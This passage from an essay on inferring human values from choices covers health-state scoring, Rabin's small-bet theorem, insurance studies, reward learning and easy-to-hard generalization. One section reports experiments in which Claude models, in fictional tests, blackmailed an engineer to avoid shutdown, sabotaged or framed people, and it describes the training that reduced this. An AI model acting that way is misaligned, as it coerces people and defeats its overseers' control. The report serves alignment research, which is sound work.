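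The size of the correction depends on which outcome Anna took as her starting point. Her answer of 0.80 corresponds to 0.61 if she started from death and saw every outcome as a gain, and to 0.74 if she started from full health and saw every other outcome as a loss. The operation still comes out ahead in both cases, by about 0.17 in the first but only 0.05 in the second.

Van Osch and colleagues applied all three corrections to 43 people's answers about six states of arthritis. They compared the results with answers to the time trade-off, a different question that asks how many years of good health would be as good as the rest of one's life with the illness. The correction that treats every outcome as a gain agreed best with the time trade-off. The researchers still favoured the correction that takes the illness as the starting point, because they had asked people to imagine already being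 ill and because they thought the time trade-off scores were too high. People dislike giving up years of life, so they put up with more illness to keep them.

In the 2001 experiment, the correction removed the discrepancy between asking for a probability and asking for a sure amount. In the later study with five methods, four to seven of the ten pairs of methods still disagreed significantly after the same correction, using the same figures from Tversky and Kahneman. Estimating the figures separately for each student reduced that number to between one and four, partly because that procedure could adjust the figures to make the methods agree.

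In *QALYs without bias*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) measured each person's loss aversion and weighting of probabilities in separate questions. Their 97 students gave the mildest of three conditions an average score of 0.75 in the standard gamble and 0.67 in the time trade-off. After correction for these biases, the scores were 0.51 and 0.49, and the methods no longer differed significantly for any of the conditions. But the official Dutch score for the same condition is 0.88, so the corrections moved both methods further from the figure for the general public. Lipman and his co-authors attribute part of the gap to their sample of young, healthy students. The agreement between the methods doesn't prove that 0.5 is right, because both may share a bias.

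Lipman and his co-authors take no position on whether loss aversion is irrational. But an adviser who uses the corrected scores to recommend an operation has to treat Anna's dread of losing her remaining health as a mistake.

### From a $100 bet to a $1,000 bet

The standard gamble involves life and death, but analysts who study attitudes to money usually start with much smaller stakes. Even perfectly consistent answers about small stakes can lead to absurd conclusions when applied to large ones.

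Suppose Anna would refuse a bet with an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, no matter how rich or poor she was. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that, if she follows expected utility theory, she must also refuse a bet with an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. The proof also assumes that an extra dollar is never worth more to her than the dollar before it.

Let w be her wealth, and let r be the value to her of the last $100 she owns:

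r = R(w) − R(w − 100).

She refuses the bet, so gaining $110 must be worth less to her than this:

R(w + 110) − R(w) < r.

Now imagine that she is $110 richer and refuses the bet again. A further $110 must be worth less than the last $100 she now owns. That $100 is part of the $110 she has just gained, and it is the top part, where dollars are worth least. It is therefore worth at most 100/110, or 10/11, of the whole, which is less than (10/11)r. Each further $110 is worth at most 10/11 as much as this upper limit for the one before, so all the money in the world is worth no more than

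r · [1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …] = 11r.

Losses work the other way. Her last $100 is worth r, and the $100 below it is worth at least r. Suppose she has lost both and refuses the bet again. Losing another $100 must then hurt more than regaining $110 would help. That $110 is made up of $100 worth at least r and $10 worth at least r/10, so the third $100 she loses is worth more than 1.1r, and the fourth is worth at least as much as the third. By the same reasoning, the limit rises by another tenth with every further $200. Losing $1,000 therefore costs her more than

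2r · (1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641) ≈ 12.2r.

No gain can be worth more than 11r, so no gain can make up for an equal chance of losing $1,000.

Expected utility theory can explain Anna's refusal of the small bet only by supposing that extra money is worth less to her as she gets richer. The refusal looks harmless because few people would think much about a $10 advantage, but the value of extra money has to fall very fast to matter over a range of $210. If she became $1,100 richer, another $110 would be worth at most 39% of r. If she became $11,000 richer, it would be worth less than a ten-thousandth of r. An adviser who fitted a reward function to her small bets and used it to plan her pension would keep her out of almost any investment that could lose money.

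### Replies to Rabin

One reply is that Anna might not refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. But if she would refuse it at any wealth from $800 below her present level to $11,000 above it, the same calculation shows that she must refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1.6 million. If she would start accepting it once she was $1,100 richer, the calculation shows only that she must refuse to risk the same loss for gains of up to about $2,500, and a sensible person might well do that. The reply therefore avoids the absurd result only if quite a modest windfall would change her attitude to a $100 bet.

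James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj gave a different reply, which Schechter (2006) describes in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*. They argued that Rabin's problem arises when the reward function scores a person's total wealth, but not when it scores income. In the proof, Anna moves up and down a single scale as she becomes richer or poorer. If R instead scores what each bet adds or takes away, she starts from zero every time, and her repeated refusals no longer build on one another. This rescues expected utility theory but somewhat weakens the proposal, because $100 won today is also $100 more wealth tomorrow. An adviser would need to know whether Anna will think of her pension as income, as wealth, or as a gain or loss since last year.

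Rabin thought loss aversion was the more likely explanation for refusing small bets. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, a loss of $100 feels as bad as a gain of $225 feels good, so Anna refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. She would still accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $2,500, so refusing the small bet doesn't imply absurd refusals of large ones. Some researchers, including Ert and Erev in a 2013 study, have questioned whether people are loss-averse when little is at stake. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* argues that these researchers used a definition that can confuse loss aversion with other parts of prospect theory, such as the weighting of probabilities.

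Loss aversion has this effect only if Anna considers each bet on its own, a habit economists call narrow framing. If she took the $110 bet 1,000 times over her life, she would gain $5,000 on average and have only about a 7% chance of losing money overall. Someone who considered small risks together would accept nearly all such bets, even if she disliked losses. Anna's refusal of a single bet may therefore reflect how she groups her decisions more than how much she values money.

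Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that arguments like Rabin's also apply to more general theories of choice under risk, so giving up expected utility theory does not by itself solve the problem.

### Insurance and savings

Rabin's proof concerns what a theory implies about large bets, whereas insurance records show what people do when they face different risks in their own lives. Many policies have a deductible, the part of any loss that the customer pays, and customers can pay more each year for a smaller one. Suppose Anna pays an extra £30 a year to reduce her deductible from £500 to £250, and makes a claim about once in twenty years. The smaller deductible saves her an average of £12.50 a year, so she is paying £17.50 a year to avoid risk.

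Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable across Contexts*, tested whether the same degree of caution could explain the deductibles that American households chose for their car and home insurance. It could not, and many households appeared more cautious about their homes. But the model assumes that households know how likely they are to make a claim. A household that overestimated its risk of burglary but not of a car accident would look more cautious about its home even if its attitude to risk was the same for both.

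Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, in *How General Are Risk Preferences*, set a lower standard, asking only whether people who take fewer risks than their colleagues in one decision also do so in others. They used the choices that thousands of employees made about five kinds of insurance offered through their employer, including health and disability cover, and about how to invest their pension savings. An employee's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice better than detailed demographic information or past claims did. Insurance choices were much less useful for predicting how much risk the employee took with pension savings. In a simple model, up to 30% of employees could have had the same attitude to risk in all six decisions.

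These results are compatible with those from car and home insurance. The most cautious people at a company can be the most cautious about both health and pensions, even if everyone is twice as cautious about one as about the other. But a ranking is of limited use to an adviser. An adviser who knows only that Anna is more cautious than most of her colleagues can't work out what share of her savings to put into stocks, especially if the colleagues' own investments are mistakes.

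Even the rankings seem to hold only when the sums at stake are similar. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018), in *Different Contexts*, compared households' deductibles for three kinds of property insurance with the limits they chose for two kinds of liability insurance, which pays when a customer injures someone or damages their property. A deductible usually puts a few hundred dollars at stake, while a liability limit can matter for claims of hundreds of thousands. The households' rankings were stable across decisions with stakes of the same magnitude, but not when the stakes were very different. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this.

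### When a measured preference carries over

An adviser can rely on a measured preference most safely when the new decision resembles the choices that revealed it, both in presentation and in stakes. Anna's choice of deductible for her car insurance is some evidence about which deductible would suit her on another policy, but much weaker evidence about how to invest her pension, even though both decisions involve money and risk.

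Some decisions also need less precise measurements than others. The operation is better than living with the illness whenever

R(illness) < 0.7 + 0.2 · R(worse condition).

If R(worse condition) is 0.4, an adviser only needs to know whether R(illness) is above or below 0.78. Scores of 0.51 and 0.61 lead to the same recommendation, so the adviser doesn't have to settle which correction is right. When a client's answers put the score close to 0.78, as Anna's uncorrected answer of 0.80 does, the recommendation depends on which method the adviser uses.

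Anna's pension adviser could ask her to choose between gambles over tens of thousands of pounds instead of relying on what she does with $100. This would be closer to the conditions in which insurance choices predict one another. But these gambles are large and unfamiliar, and the proposal is not to take such choices at face value.

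## Teaching machines values from the cases people find easy

Lipman and his co-authors used separate questions to measure each person's loss aversion before correcting that person's answers about illness. They knew from prospect theory which biases to look for. Computer scientists have tried to correct for biases without specifying them in advance. They write programs that learn what mistakes a person makes on tasks where her goal is known, and then allow for the same mistakes on other tasks.

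Suppose Anna agrees to play a game where her only goal is to score points, and points count the same whenever she earns them. Offered 60 points now or 100 next round, she picks each about half the time. The rules fix her reward function, so her planner must be discounting later points to 60% of their real value. Suppose she is also indifferent between £60 today and £100 next year. If she plans for money as she plans for points, the whole discount is a mistake, and by her own values £100 next year is worth as much as £100 today. If her planner works differently with money, she may care less about next year, in which case an adviser who corrected her would be wrong.

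### Learning how a person plans

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this approach on simulated people. Because the researchers had chosen these people's values themselves, they could check what the program inferred. Each simulated person moved around a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. Every step had some chance of going sideways instead. One person planned perfectly, and five had a bias:

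- The naive person sets off for a large reward but stops at a smaller one on the way, without having foreseen the temptation.
- The sophisticated person foresees the temptation and takes a longer, more dangerous route around it.
- The overconfident person underestimates the chance of slipping and walks close to the penalties.
- The underconfident person overestimates that chance and makes long detours.
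- The myopic person looks only a few steps ahead and may never notice the largest reward.

The researchers also made a noisy version of each of the six, which gave them twelve people in all.

The researchers represented the planner as a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers. The network takes a map and a reward function and predicts what the person would do on every square. The researchers could calculate how a small change in the network or the rewards would alter the predictions, so they could hold one fixed and adjust the other until the predictions matched what the person did.

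If the planner could be anything, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would apply, and the behaviour would reveal nothing about the rewards. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans the same way in all sufficiently similar environments. They then tried two algorithms, each with one further assumption.

Algorithm 1 assumes that the observer knows the person's goals in some tasks. It fits the network to 7,000 grids with known rewards to model how this person turns rewards into moves. It then keeps the network fixed and infers the rewards in 1,000 other grids from the person's behaviour there.

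Algorithm 2 assumes instead that the person is close to optimal. The researchers first train the network to copy an optimal planner on simulated grids. They use this network to make a first guess at the rewards behind the real behaviour. They then adjust the network and the rewards together, so that the network can depart from optimal planning where that fits the behaviour better.

To score each method, the researchers planned as well as possible for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the available true reward this earned:

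| How the network models the person | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67% |
| Assumes noisily rational planning | 80% |
| Learns the planner from known goals (Algorithm 1) | 90% |
| Starts from perfect planning, then learns (Algorithm 2) | 86% |
| Learns planner and rewards together from no starting point | 3% |

The last row shows the results without the assumption that people are close to optimal. After rearranging the walls, the researchers also tested how well each method predicted the perfect planner's moves. The method with no starting point predicted 72% of moves correctly, compared with 62% for Algorithm 1 and 64% for Algorithm 2. So the method that best predicted the planner was almost useless for helping her, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

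Shah and colleagues were nevertheless disappointed with learning the planner. A neural network only approximates planning, and the approximation reduces the reward earned. When they replaced the network with an exact calculation of perfect planning, they earned between 88% and 99% of the possible reward for the six people without noise. This was more than either algorithm earned, even though five of the six people were biased. But for two of the noisy people, the exact calculation earned only 9%.

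The exact calculation may have worked despite bias because mistakes mattered little in this task. A biased person who reaches the best square and stays there shows the observer where it is, even if she took an odd route. But someone watching Anna put off her pension form would never see her reach the right savings rate.

### When the planner changes

Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the same planner operates in both settings. They think people probably use rules of thumb suited to each kind of task, and so have different biases in each. The insurance records also suggest this, since caution about small sums was a poor guide to caution about large ones.

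A planner that is nearly the same may not be good enough either. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Hong and colleagues that, in tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed planner can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred values.

Schwarzer and his colleagues dropped the planner. They trained a network on pairs of behaviour and known rewards, so that it could infer what someone wants directly from what she does. On Shah's grids this earned nearly all the possible reward for every kind of simulated person. They also tested it on a simulated robot arm, with 1,280 training tasks and 100 recordings of each. In one experiment the goal was to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but the recordings showed the arm only reaching towards the target, as a person might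 point. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average. One trained on the true rewards covered 90%, and robots that imitated the recordings made no progress.

The method also worked when the arm consistently reached for the wrong place, as long as the right place could be inferred from the wrong one. Someone who always reaches for the mirror image of what she wants is a physical version of the reversed pair. Observing her when her goals are known reveals the reversal without assuming that she is rational.

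Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, no method could do better with the same evidence. The proof holds only if behaviour in use comes from the same distribution as behaviour in training. Hard cases break this condition almost by definition, because they are situations where an observer suspects that people choose differently from how they do in the trusted domain.

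Someone also has to know the goals of the training tasks. In a simulation, the programmer sets them. With real people, an experimenter can assign a goal and hope they adopt it, or make a mild normative assumption that everybody takes for granted, such as that drivers don't want to hit things.

### Human observers as the standard

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Owain Evans and his co-authors did not know their diners' true rewards, so they compared their program with human observers. They justified the comparison by assuming that people are good at working out what others want in simple, familiar settings. This applies the proposal's first premise to judging other people's choices instead of making one's own.

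In one experiment, 120 people saw evidence that a man preferred a vegetarian café, then looked at a map of his walk to lunch. Some saw him take the shortest path to the café and turn into a donut shop on the way. Others saw him reach the café by a longer path that avoided the shop. Both groups gave the highest ratings to explanations involving temptation, with the man giving in to it in the first case and avoiding it in the second.

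In another experiment, people had no earlier evidence and did not know what the diner knew. This time they tended to explain the same walks by his preferences or by false beliefs, such as not knowing that the noodle shop he was heading for was closed. The program and the people agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation.

Agreement was weaker where it mattered most. When 50 people saw the diner choose donuts twice and the café once, 54% concluded that he preferred the café, close to the program's 59%. With a margin of error of seven points, 54% is hard to tell from an even split. Even if most people had agreed with the program, this would have shown only that it shared their normative assumptions, which could still be wrong about the diner. Evans and his co-authors called finding a better standard a priority for further work.

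### Weighting choices by their reliability

An observer doesn't have to sort choices into trusted and untrusted. The noisily rational model allows for degrees of trust if each type of choice, k, has its own β:

P(c | R, β_k) = exp(β_k · R(c)) / Σ exp(β_k · R(c′)), summed over all the options c′.

Suppose an assistant can't tell whether Anna cares more about a fast journey or about a seat. On one hypothesis, the fast train is worth one unit more to her than the empty one, and on the other it is worth one unit less. Each trip on the fast train multiplies the odds that she cares more about speed by exp(β), and each trip on the empty one divides them by the same factor.

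Anna compares two timetables at her kitchen table and picks the fast train. On five mornings when she is late, she takes the empty one. The assistant starts with even odds on whether she prefers fast trains or empty ones, and β sets how far it trusts each choice. With a β of 3 for the careful choice and 0.2 for the rushed ones, the odds in favour of speed become exp(3 − 5 × 0.2), or about 7 to 1. With a β of 1 for all six, they become exp(1 − 5), or about 1 to 55, which favours the empty train.

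The trusted domain is the special case in which β is high inside the domain and zero outside it. Giving choices outside the domain a little weight uses evidence that a strict cut-off would discard, but it protects an observer only from errors that cancel out. Suppose the empty train leaves from the nearest platform, and Anna takes it whenever she is late, only because it is closest. After 15 such mornings, her rushed choices exactly offset her one careful choice, and after 30, the assistant's estimate of the probability that she prefers speed is about 5%. With a β of zero for rushed choices, the estimate would have stayed at 95%.

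In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues studied how much harm a wrong β does. They considered three ways a person can guide a robot: demonstrating a task, choosing between two routes, and pressing a stop button. Earlier researchers had often used the same β for every kind of guidance, but Ghosal's team estimated a separate one for each by giving people a known goal and observing how well they pursued it.

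They found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If a person always chooses the best option, her true reward function is among those that fit her choices best, whatever positive β the robot uses. But suppose she makes one choice that falls short of the best by an amount L. Then

P(choice | true R, β) ≤ exp(−β · L).

For a shortfall of one unit, this limit is 0.37 when β is 1 and about 0.00005 when β is 10. A robot that overestimates β will practically rule out her real values because of one mistake, while one that underestimates it will learn more slowly. Ghosal and his co-authors therefore advise guessing low when a good estimate of β isn't available.

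This advice has an exception when the robot decides what to ask. In one simulation, people were poor at demonstrating (β = 0.1) and very good at comparing (β = 10). A robot that assumed a β of 1 for both asked the wrong questions, partly because it underrated the comparisons.

Relying on simple choices such as comparisons can make sense even if people are equally noisy at everything. Someone who demonstrates a route is choosing among all possible routes, and if she chooses almost at random, she will probably pick one that reveals little about what she values. A robot can limit a comparison to two routes that would reveal a lot. In the simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when β was low, but less informative when it was high.

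Ghosal and his co-authors also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β helped when people were short-sighted or overweighted the most intense moments of an experience, but not when they were optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The best-fitting β for an optimist varied from one goal to another, so the β that the robot learned on a known goal was a poor guide to the next. For extremely short-sighted people, β was stable and the model matched their behaviour closely, but this was not enough to infer what they wanted, because nearly every reward function matched that behaviour equally well.

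The same researchers then tested seven people, who demonstrated routes using deliberately slippery controls and also compared pairs of routes. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people already made almost perfectly. The sample was very small, and Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that outside a laboratory it may be hard to get people to adopt a goal just so that a robot can measure their mistakes. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats six kinds of feedback, including ratings and corrections, as noisy choices in the same way, so there are more βs to measure.

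### Using speed to measure strength

Easy choices often show which option someone prefers but not how strongly. Under the noisily rational model with a β of 1, someone takes an option that is four units better 98% of the time, and one that is eight units better 99.97% of the time. After twenty choices, an observer would probably have seen few or no exceptions in either case, and couldn't tell the weaker preference from the stronger one.

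Response times can help because people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) reports that timing adds information mainly where preferences are strong and does no harm where they are weak. An observer who timed Anna choosing £200 next month over £100 today might therefore learn something about how strongly she preferred to wait, which the choice alone does not show.

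Later researchers have applied the idea to training reward models, which learn to score options from people's comparisons. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that response times take almost no effort to collect and don't interrupt the person choosing. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses them as a sign of how strong a preference is, and cites evidence that a reward model handles new cases better when it learns the strength of preferences as well as which option people prefer. Habit and temptation also make people choose quickly, and none of this work solves that problem.

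### From easy questions to hard ones

Researchers can study extrapolation directly in language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers want these models to answer questions so difficult that few people can supply correct answers for training. One approach is to train a model only on questions that people can answer reliably, then test it on harder ones.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, did this with school and university science questions, arithmetic problems and general-knowledge trivia. They measured success on the hard questions by

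(score after easy training − score with no training) / (score after hard training − score with no training).

If a model scores 50% with no training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, the easy questions produced 80% of the improvement that the hard ones did. In most of the experiments, this ratio was between 70% and 100%, sometimes with only ten easy examples. It fell as the gap in difficulty between the training and test questions grew. On university science questions, it was 74% for a model given questions for 13- to 14-year-olds and 57% for one given questions for 8- to 9-year-olds.

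Easy examples could even be the better choice. When the researchers mislabelled 10% of the easy examples and 20% of the hard ones, the model did better on hard questions after training on the easy set. An observer faces the same trade-off in deciding whether to learn from Anna's pension decisions.

Hase and his co-authors think the easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has from its training text, rather than teach it new skills. If they are right, the method works only where such knowledge exists. Ten examples of Anna's lunches could not bring out facts about her attitude to old age that are not in the model's training data.

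*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), by Zhiqing Sun and colleagues, is closer to the proposal's structure. They assumed that human supervision is good on easy tasks and used it to train an evaluator, a program that scores answers. On harder tasks, the evaluator scored the answers instead of people, and its scores were used either to pick the best of several answers or to train another model. The evaluator plays the role of the reward function.

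Later results are less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked the questions in six collections by how well thousands of language models had answered them. They divided each collection into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level and tested them on the other nine. The models improved mostly on nearby levels. On levels far from the one used for training, the training sometimes made models worse.

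The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they define difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues found that the questions people consider hard are often not the ones models get wrong. Questions that are easy for people therefore include some that are hard for models, and training on them gives a model practice across most of its own range of difficulty. An observer following the proposal would choose training cases that are easy for people, as Hase and colleagues did. But how far the learning generalizes may depend on which cases the machine processes in similar ways, and the observer can't judge that by intuition.

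The training method matters too. Kordi and colleagues trained models only by having them copy correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on easier planning problems and tested them on harder ones. Every method except plain copying helped, and a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers, helped most. But when the procedure stayed the same and its representation changed, the training barely transferred and sometimes made performance worse. Difficulty may therefore be less of an obstacle than a change of format, much as a change in the pension form affects Anna more than it should.

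### Leaving out the difficult preferences

In all these experiments, someone had correct answers to the hard questions to mark the results against. The same rules of arithmetic apply to a two-step sum and an eight-step sum, so there is a clear fact about whether a model has applied those rules correctly to the longer sum. No one has an answer key for what Anna should do about her pension. High marks on university physics are evidence that machines can extend a pattern from easy cases to hard ones, but not that a person's values follow the same pattern in both.

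Developers commonly train language models on pairs of responses in which a person or another program has marked one as better. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of leaving out the hardest pairs. They trained models on half of the pairs and measured difficulty by how badly those models predicted the preferred response in the other half. Dropping the worst-predicted pairs raised the final model's win rate by 9% to 16% in a standard comparison with another model's answers.

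"Hard" here means hard for the model to predict, and the person who judged a hard pair may have had no doubt about it, so this is weaker support for trusting easy choices than it seems. The researchers argue that most of the hard pairs were beyond the model's ability, not mislabeled. Larger models did best with more of the data, from 64% for the smallest to 81% for the largest. Reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help, though it should have if most of those labels were wrong. That test can't detect careless labels, however, because a label chosen at random is still random when reversed.

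The method resembles the coherence criterion that Bernheim and Rangel considered, since it keeps the choices one would expect from a person's other choices. The win rate doesn't show how the model does on the kinds of case that Gao and colleagues removed, because it is an average over 805 varied requests. A model can improve on average while getting worse at the few requests that involve a difficult judgement.

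### What carried over in training Claude

The closest thing to a test of values in unfamiliar situations comes from the AI company Anthropic. In some fictional test scenarios, its model Claude had threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models to find training that would prevent such behaviour, including in situations unlike those used in the training.

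Researchers first tried training on about 10,000 stories much like the tests, in which the AI always behaved well. Averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the stories also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1%. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations.

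In a different set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. The AI had no goal of its own to protect and took no action. Training on three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this material reduced the misbehaviour rate as much as training on about 85 million tokens of stories resembling the tests. The resulting model also had the best overall score in the audits.

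The adviser is in the position Rawls wanted for his judges, but that alone doesn't explain the result. The researchers had a Claude model rewrite each piece of advice to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, even though the AI was still only giving advice.

Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving admirably, also generalised. It cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Kutasov and his co-authors don't fully understand why these methods work, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

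These experiments support the idea that a machine can carry values from one kind of situation to another. They offer less support for choosing the training cases by how easy they are, because the users' dilemmas were difficult and moderately serious. Anthropic also didn't have to infer the values from anyone's choices, since it had written them down with reasons. An observer who watches Anna buy lunch sees what she picks but not why, and in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training on good behaviour without good reasons carried over least.

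## Why easy cases can leave the values in hard cases open

Suppose an observer has found a domain where Anna always chooses well by her own values, has good reason to trust her there, and has watched her choices in it for years. The observer still needs the proposal's third premise, that the values behind her easy choices are also her values in hard cases. Watching her buy more sandwiches didn't show whether she had picked the wrong pension fund. The uncertainty also grows quickly with the number of hard cases.

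### Counting what remains possible

Suppose Anna faces n hard cases with two options each, such as whether to save for old age, whether to have a risky operation and whether to move abroad for a partner. If what she values in each case has no connection with what she values in any other case, easy or hard, then 2ⁿ patterns of values fit her easy choices. For twenty hard cases, that is 1,048,576 patterns. Her easy choices are equally likely under all of them, so observing a thousand more of her sandwich choices would not rule out any pattern or make one more probable than another.

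Suppose Anna loses one unit of value each time an adviser recommends the option she values less. Any set of recommendations is wrong in half the cases when averaged over all the patterns, so she loses n/2 or more under at least one pattern. If the adviser tosses a coin for each case, her expected loss is n/2 whichever pattern is hers, and no adviser can guarantee a smaller expected loss. The worst possible loss is n, so this matches Armstrong and Mindermann's limit of half the maximum regret for an observer who assumes nothing about a person's rationality. Being completely right about the easy cases doesn't improve that guarantee in the hard ones.

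Hard cases are seldom so unconnected. Suppose that Anna scores every option by adding up three things, each with a fixed weight:

R = w₁ · money + w₂ · free time + w₃ · company.

Twenty hard cases then have at most 2 × (1 + 19 + 171) = 382 possible patterns, by a standard formula from geometry. Her easy choices can reduce this number further, provided that all three things vary among them. If she trades money against time every day but no easy choice affects how much company she has, an observer can learn the ratio of w₁ to w₂ exactly and still know nothing about w₃. The observer then couldn't tell whether she should move to be near her sister if that meant less pay and a longer journey to work. Seeing whether she pays extra to have lunch with a friend would help more with that question than observing another ten years of her train journeys.

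### Planners that switch between situations

The same gap appears when we ask which planners fit Anna's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann model manipulation with a planner that is fully rational in one set of situations and indifferent in another. If we apply this planner to Anna, making it rational in the trusted domain and indifferent in hard cases, she chooses perfectly at lunch whatever she wants to eat, but her actual behaviour in hard cases doesn't depend on what she wants.

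This planner passes even the strict test of near-rationality, which requires low regret in the trusted domain for a wide range of reward functions. Yet it is compatible with any values in the hard cases. The proof is the one used to show that any reward function fits any behaviour, applied only to the hard cases. Programs that learn a person's biases from tasks with known goals rule out such a planner only by assuming that people plan the same way on other tasks.

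A reward function can also favor different things in different situations. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that ordinary predictions face a similar problem. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2100, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims make different predictions about emeralds not examined before 2100.

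Anna may want to pay less for the same thing, or she may want to pay less when the price is under £50 and more when it is higher. Both descriptions fit all her lunches. Hardly anyone would take the second seriously, but it is difficult to say why without assuming the answer. An obvious reason to prefer "green" to "grue" is that "grue" is more complicated, because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2100 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise, so for them the definition of "green" would be the one that mentions a date.

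Armstrong and Mindermann's measure of simplicity has the same weakness. The shortest programs that produce a given output in two programming languages differ in length by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages. Goodman's solution was to prefer terms that people have long used to make successful predictions. For values, this would mean relying on everyday categories such as money, comfort and fairness. That is sensible when choosing a pension, but a good record in everyday life gives less reason to trust these categories in a choice that nobody has faced.

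A prediction about Anna's values is harder to check than one about the colour of emeralds. Someone can dig up an emerald in 2100 and look at it, but an observer who waits until Anna faces a hard case sees only what she chooses, and she may choose badly.

### Does simplicity pick out the right values?

Preferring simpler hypotheses didn't help distinguish Anna's real values from their opposites, because reversing both the planner and the reward function added almost nothing to the description. This preference is more useful after a normative assumption has ruled out the reversed pair in the trusted domain. A planner that pursues her values when she chooses lunch but acts against them when she chooses a pension needs an extra instruction about when to switch. If each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's probability, a ten-bit instruction makes the hypothesis about a thousand times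 less likely.

However, the proposal itself uses a switching planner. A planner that is near-rational in easy cases and often mistaken in hard ones needs an instruction about when to switch and a description of the mistakes. The shortest planner that satisfies the first premise is rational everywhere. A preference for short planners therefore tends to lead us to interpret mistakes as values. If Anna picks the pension fund with high fees, this preference favours the conclusion that she likes paying high fees.

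Counting such mistakes as values makes the reward function longer, so the observer has to compare the total lengths of the accounts. Suppose the values behind Anna's easy choices explain 12 of 20 hard ones. An observer who assumes she is always rational might have to add a separate exception to R for each of the other eight, at perhaps ten bits each, or 80 bits in total. An observer who allows for mistakes might explain all eight with a single rule in the planner, "accept whichever option is already ticked", which takes 30 bits. On these figures, the account that allows for mistakes is 50 bits shorter.

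But the observer could instead put the rule in the reward function, as a bonus for accepting the ticked option, and this would also take about 30 bits. An observer can always do this, because a greedy planner with a tailored reward function can reproduce any behaviour. The bias then counts as a preference, and the description is hardly any longer.

Requiring R to score only outcomes would exclude the bonus, because the tick is not part of what Anna gets. Simplicity alone could not exclude it. This requirement is a normative assumption, and it leaves open whether a liking for certainty is a bias.

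Alternatively, the observer could ignore the hard choices and look for the simplest reward function that explains the easy ones. This avoids mistaking errors in hard cases for values. But the simplest reward function leaves out anything that never affected an easy choice. If none of Anna's easy choices involved company, w₃ would be set to zero, and an adviser using that function would tell her to stay where the pay was better. Extending a simple reward function to hard cases can also go wrong even when it leaves nothing out, as Rabin showed with small bets.

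### Inferring values from other values

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives a different reason to think that hard cases are connected to easy ones. De Font-Reaulx asks how a machine could learn what people value in situations they have never encountered, and calls this the value generalization problem. For example, de Font-Reaulx has never had a chance to run away from a scorpion in the bedroom, but certainly doesn't want one there, and is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron, a complete stranger, doesn't either. This is because a scorpion threatens people's health, which nearly everyone values.

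Statistics about other people can sometimes do the same job, as when a music service predicts which unfamiliar bands someone will like. De Font-Reaulx thinks this won't work for highly personal circumstances, or for events that have never happened before. Instead, a machine should learn how a person's values depend on one another. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference that o makes, by her own beliefs, to the expected value of some other outcome xᵢ.

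Suppose Miriam values catching flu at −10 and avoiding it at 0, and believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. If she doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake, it is worth (−10 × 0.04) − (−10 × 0.10) = 0.6 to her. An observer who sees her get vaccinated can infer that she wants to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx argues that inverse reinforcement learning does not capture this connection. A program might assign a reward to vaccination itself and infer nothing about how she values avoiding flu.

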